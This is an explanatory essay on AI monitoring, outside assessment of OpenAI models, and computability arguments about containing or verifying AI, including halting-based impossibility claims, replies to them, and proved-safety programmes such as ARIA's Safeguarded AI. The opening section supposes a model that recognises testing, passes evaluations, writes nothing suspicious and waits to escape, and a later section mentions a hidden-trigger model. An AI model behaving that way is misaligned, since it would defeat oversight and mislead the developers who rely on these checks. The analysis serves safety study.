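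A monitor that catches 99% of failures would still miss 30 of the 3,000 in the example of a billion uses. Developers also test monitors mostly on kinds of misbehaviour they already know, and the success rate on unfamiliar kinds may be much lower. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The company has proposed that AI developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, but does not say how anyone would enforce this.

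OpenAI combines these protections so that one can stop a failure that another misses. If three protections each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But the failures may share a cause. A model that can tell when it is being tested might pass its evaluations, make no attempt to escape during the trials, and write nothing suspicious in its reasoning. If the three protections always failed together, they would do so 1% of the time. Testing each one separately cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

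### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
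- Demanding tests do not lead models to do so.
- Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The claim about internal use concerns a finite number of past runs. If the records are complete, assessors could in principle examine every run, though they would still have to recognise a well-disguised attempt. The claim about detection also covers attempts that nobody has seen yet, so checking past records cannot prove it.

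Readers outside OpenAI will see only part of the evidence. Apollo plans to publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can judge.

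## Arguments from undecidability to AI safety, and the replies

OpenAI's safety cases accept some risk because nobody can check everything an agent might do. Several researchers have argued that the undecidability of halting makes it impossible, even in principle, to verify a sufficiently capable AI. Others accept the same theorems and conclude that developers should build only AI systems they can prove safe.

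### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make the best-known argument for impossibility. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that someone has written a function, Harm(R, D), which always stops and correctly determines whether program R harms humans when it runs on input D. For any Turing machine T and input I, a programmer could then write:

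```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The second line runs only if T halts, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had the function Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

This result concerns all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program on any input, that it takes the state of the world as its input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. The whole argument is then:

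1. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program harms humans.
2. A superintelligence can run every program on every input.
3. Containing it requires knowing in advance which of these runs would do harm.
4. Therefore no algorithm can contain it.

The first premise is a theorem, but the second confuses the ability to compute anything with the ability to do harm with the result. An interpreter can run any program written in its language, but if the language has no instruction for using a network, none of those programs will use one. A reader can confirm this from the list of instructions, whatever the programs compute. Whether a program will do harm is undecidable only if a harmful operation is available and can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. It is hard to remove the harmful operation from an AI that writes text for people to read, though, because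 the text itself may persuade someone to do harm.

The third premise depends on an unusually strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it run otherwise. A strategy that blocked every harmful run and a few harmless ones would not meet this definition, although most people would say it contained the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checking is possible, and conclude that people must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But all the errors can be refusals of harmless runs, as they are with any sound checker.

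Pérez-Acle, who borrows the HaltHarm construction, works out what such a gatekeeper can guarantee. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other safe programs may be on the list or off it. The list is easy to make if the gatekeeper only has to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, but no such list exists if it has to admit every safe program.

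He also shows that the wording of a rule matters. If a program ever performs a forbidden operation, someone who watches for long enough will see it, but watching can never confirm that it won't. For the rule "answer every request eventually", no method can confirm all the programs that comply or all those that don't. He therefore advises rule writers to require something visible, such as a signed record that the program publishes before it acts.

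Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a checker would have to simulate the program in isolation, but the parity proof for the three-bit machine uses no simulation. They suggest that checking a superintelligence must be harder than finding busy beavers, and note that about 40 five-line machines were still undecided. Contributors to bbchallenge.org have since settled all of those. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. People have proved the seL4 kernel correct, but nobody knows whether Antihydra, a much smaller six-line machine, halts.

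### Arbitrary programs and particular systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem that no method works for all programs, but rejects the conclusion that none can work for a particular AI. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify.

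Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence runs arbitrary programs. Their Cambridge critics answer that developers could design one that doesn't, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. They add that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

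The logical point is correct, because undecidability is a property of a whole class of programs, not a single one. The point about design has become harder to apply. Developers now routinely let agents write and run their own code, so many AI systems run programs that nobody chose in advance. Developers can still restrict what that code may do, for example by running it on a machine with no network connection. A proof that the restrictions work would cover every program run under them, if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the outside world are true.

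The Cambridge authors also write that it takes deliberate effort to create a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra is a partial counterexample, since it turned up in a systematic search and nobody designed it to be difficult. Such cases may well be rare among programs that people write for a purpose. The Cambridge authors call the unintended consequences of complex programs "a great potential source of risk" and don't claim that AI will be predictable in practice.

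The two sides are close on this last point. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and without disaster. They say computability theory cannot settle whether the same would be true of a superintelligence.

### The finite-memory objection

No physical machine with a fixed memory can run every program on every input, so the second premise is literally false of any such machine. The computer scientist Victor Yodaiken has taken this kind of objection furthest, arguing in 2019 that the halting problem has no relevance to programming. Some decidable problems are hopeless in practice, and some undecidable ones can be solved in the cases that come up, so a programmer can't tell from a problem's decidability whether a computer can check real programs. He also rejects the common reply that a user can always add another disk, because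 that would take an immortal user and an infinite supply of matter.

Yodaiken is right that Turing's theorem does not apply to a machine of fixed size, and that feasibility is a separate question. But calling the halting problem irrelevant goes too far. The same diagonal argument, applied to programs with a time limit, proves that every checker that is always correct is slow on at least one of them. A company that wants one checker for machines of every size also faces the original problem, because no single bound on memory covers them all.

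The usual answer to the finite-memory objection is that decidable does not mean feasible. This rescues part of the case for impossibility:

| Claim | Reply: we only check particular systems | Reply: real machines have finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can tell whether each program does harm | Still true, but we may not need one | False for machines of one fixed size, true if one checker must handle every size |
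| Every always-correct checker is extremely slow on some program | Still true, but our system may not be one of the hard cases | Proved for programs with a time limit, only believed for programs with a memory limit |
| Nobody can prove a particular AI safe | Does not follow | Does not follow |

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI systems so that nobody has to. They assume that someone has supplied a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned, in their sense, if the judge approves its output for every input. Their plan has three parts:

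- The AI must always halt. A counter can enforce this by forcing the system into a final state after a set number of steps.
- Developers start from a few components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an endless supply of systems that have the property by construction.
- Alternatively, the judge checks each output as the AI runs and replaces any that it disapproves of with a fixed, acceptable one.

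One proposal is a limit of around 2^80 steps and a set of about 2^5 final states, few enough for human experts to examine each one. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take 38 million years, so a practical limit would have to be much lower.

Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties of a program decidable, including alignment, though Melo and colleagues claim it is. For example, a program could take a whole number and answer "bad" if it is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and "good" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it answers "bad" for some input only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. No algorithm can tell, for every program that always halts, whether it ever answers "bad". Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because for any machine we can write a program that takes a number n, runs the machine for n steps,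 and answers "bad" if the machine has halted by then. That program always halts, and it answers "bad" for some n exactly if the machine halts. Alignment is decidable in Melo and colleagues' scheme because they also fix the input length at L bits, so a checker can try all 2^L inputs, which they acknowledge is intractable.

Composing proved parts works well for halting, because two programs that always halt will also halt when one runs after the other. Many other properties are not preserved when parts are combined. Suppose a tank drains 10 litres a minute and each of two controllers lets in at most 6. Either controller alone is safe, but together they can let in 12 litres a minute and flood the tank. Developers would therefore have to prove that each way of combining parts preserves the property. Melo and colleagues require this proof, but they have left applying their approach to language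 models for future work.

Using the filter doesn't require understanding the AI, which is a great advantage. It guarantees an approved output as long as the AI and the judge both halt and the fixed replacement is acceptable. But the judge assesses one output at a time, while an agent acts many times and might order a dangerous quantity of a chemical in a hundred small purchases that each look harmless. The paper acknowledges that putting a language model in a loop can break both guarantees, because the agent may not halt and the judge was defined only for single outputs. Halting can also be unsafe, for example when the AI is flying an aircraft.

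Their own answer to the finite-memory objection is that checking one computer would require a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on without end. But a computer with about twice the memory has enough memory to check a closed machine, though not enough time. Each checker also doesn't need an exhaustive check of its own, because people can prove a short checking program correct.

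### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Melo and colleagues published a later version in 2025 and claimed in its title that machines that halt "resolve" the undecidability of alignment. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite machines bring back undecidability in another form. He relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

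The theorem concerns sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Such a sentence describes a structure, which is a set of things and the relations between them. Suppose each person in a group points at one person in the group. The sentence "nobody has two people pointing at them, and somebody has nobody pointing at them" is false if the group is finite, because n people pointing at n different people must include everyone as a target. It can be true if the group is infinite, for example when person 1 points at person 2, person 2 at person 3, and so on, with nobody pointing at person 1.

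A computer can determine whether a sentence is true in a given finite structure by checking every case. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof encodes runs of Turing machines as structures. Each machine M has a sentence describing a table with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence requires the first row to show the starting tape, each later row to follow from the one above by M's rules, and some row to show M halting. A finite table like this exists exactly if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly if M never halts. An algorithm that could recognise which sentences are true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

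Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem as follows:

1. An AI that rewrites itself may end up in any finite configuration.
2. A guarantee of its safety must therefore hold in all finite structures.
3. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary safety requirement does so.
4. Therefore restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not make it verifiable.

The second premise requires more than anyone needs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when the size of the structures has no upper limit. There are only finitely many possible devices with at most 10^30 bits, so whether a requirement holds for all of them is decidable, though checking case by case would be hopelessly slow. Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking any one fixed structure is decidable.

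The conclusion also repeats the step that the Cambridge authors criticised, which is to apply a result about arbitrary requirements to a particular one. Some requirements have a short proof that covers every size at once, as the parity proof does.

For a single fixed environment, Gumbau Mezquita claims that some requirements have no sub-exponential checking procedure if P and PSPACE are different. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. When n is large, a procedure that takes 2^√n steps is slower than any polynomial-time procedure but far faster than one that takes 2^n steps. When n is 400, the first takes about a million steps and the second about 10^120. To rule out procedures like the first, he would need a stronger assumption about how long these problems take. He also writes that this checking demands an explosion of memory, but the explosion is in time, since problems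 in PSPACE need only polynomial memory.

Another of his theorems states that any bounded verifier that accepts correct evidence can approve a system forever while the system keeps violating the requirement. The proof covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. It constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, like a language model with a hidden trigger. The theorem is a sound warning about testing, but the proof doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program. For example, if a program returns 2x for every whole number x, one line of algebra proves that it never returns an odd number.

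### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's point about self-modification deserves more weight. He considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will keep it safe. This follows from applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after a rewrite.

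A proof about one version of a system may not cover the next. Verifying the new version takes time, so the system must either wait or run without a proof. The same is true whenever developers retrain a neural network, because a verifier's results hold only for the weights it examined.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. This is too strong. Suppose a program answers 2 to every question, and each rewrite adds 2 to its answer. Its behaviour never stops changing, but by induction its answers are always even. A more useful example is a system that installs new code only with a proof that the code is safe. If the first version is safe and the proof checker is sound, every later version is safe too, though the system would have to forgo any improvement whose safety it couldn't prove. Gumbau Mezquita describes such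 arrangements as sacrifices of speed or generality, and he defines general AI as capable of unrestricted self-modification. His conclusion therefore depends largely on this definition.

He makes a similar argument against using one AI to supervise another. He reasons that to understand a general AI, the supervisor must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true if the supervisor has to work out unaided what the other system will do. But if the supervised AI must supply a proof, the supervisor can be a simple, fixed program that checks it. For example, Coq checked the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, although it could not have found the proof by itself.

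### The case for proved guarantees

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control. They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible, so a valid proof constrains it in a way that testing does not. Such proofs are hard for people to find, but AI can increasingly find them, and a short program that people can inspect can check them.

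Undecidability is no objection to this plan, because developers don't need a method that works for every program. They would use only systems that come with a proof and discard the rest. The theorems leave open whether useful AI systems will have proofs that anyone can find.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024): a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For an AI that balances a power grid, the model would cover generators, power lines and demand, and the specification might set a maximum probability of a blackout. The proof could show that the AI keeps the probability below this maximum, provided the model is accurate.

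The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

### Modelling the world and specifying harm

Critics of these proposals mostly raise objections unrelated to computability. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such sets. Dickson argues that even with complete rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. A flawless proof about the power grid might still fail to prevent a blackout if the model left out a storm or a faulty switch.

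Biology is an extreme case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic compared what some proposals demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that a model would also have to include quantum chemistry. Anyone trying to prove that a new molecule designed by an AI could not harm people would face this difficulty.

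Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis as revised in May 2026, describes methods that partly answer this criticism. The programme aims to support models that give ranges of probabilities where exact ones are unknown, so a guarantee need not depend on perfect data. A specification might then set an upper bound on how likely the AI is to cause harm, compared with doing nothing. However, very wide ranges lead to bounds too weak to be useful, and ranges don't help with a danger that the model omits. For omitted dangers, Ammann proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model, which may give a warning but is not a proof.

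Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Alfonseca and colleagues write HarmHumans() as if it were a single instruction. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, though they call defining it the main difficulty in practice. Gumbau Mezquita assumes a fixed set of safe behaviours. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation "is a specified event, not a model of harm". The impossibility arguments and the proposal for machines that halt therefore all assume that someone has already defined what counts as harm.

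A checker can work with a definition of harm that lists particular events, such as sending data to an unauthorised server, but it will miss any harm not on the list. A definition that refers to harm in general covers everything but is too vague to test. The same message about medicine doses may help one reader and injure another, so its harmfulness depends on facts outside the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues end with an old illustration of the problem, taken from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The wish came true exactly as he had worded it, so a proof that the result met his specification would have been valid.

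### The change of course in 2026

ARIA has since moved away from its original plan. Its £59 million programme now concentrates on general tools for modelling and proof and on applying them to cybersecurity, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on AI that controls physical systems and, as Ammann explains, moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to the tools.

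ARIA made the change because AI had advanced faster than it expected, an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, and companies had made high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA had hoped they might not do. These reasons had little to do with undecidability or failed proofs. The change is therefore weak evidence that the critics were right about modelling the physical world, but it also means the programme will test their objection less directly than first planned.

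Some of that work continues. One team is applying the approach to pharmaceutical supply chains and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building a library of mathematical models. Much of the effort in such a project goes into learning how the system works before anyone can prove anything about it.

The cybersecurity part consists of eight projects with a total of £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Specifications are easier to write for security than for harm in general. A rule such as "this program can never read that program's memory" is precise, and the seL4 proofs show that people can prove that real operating-system code follows such rules. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds also welcomed using AI to build verified software, but he denied that this could replace other work on AI safety. He thought that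 developers who built only such tools could not compete with those building general AI.

Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Her programme therefore also covers tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how people who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on a specification.
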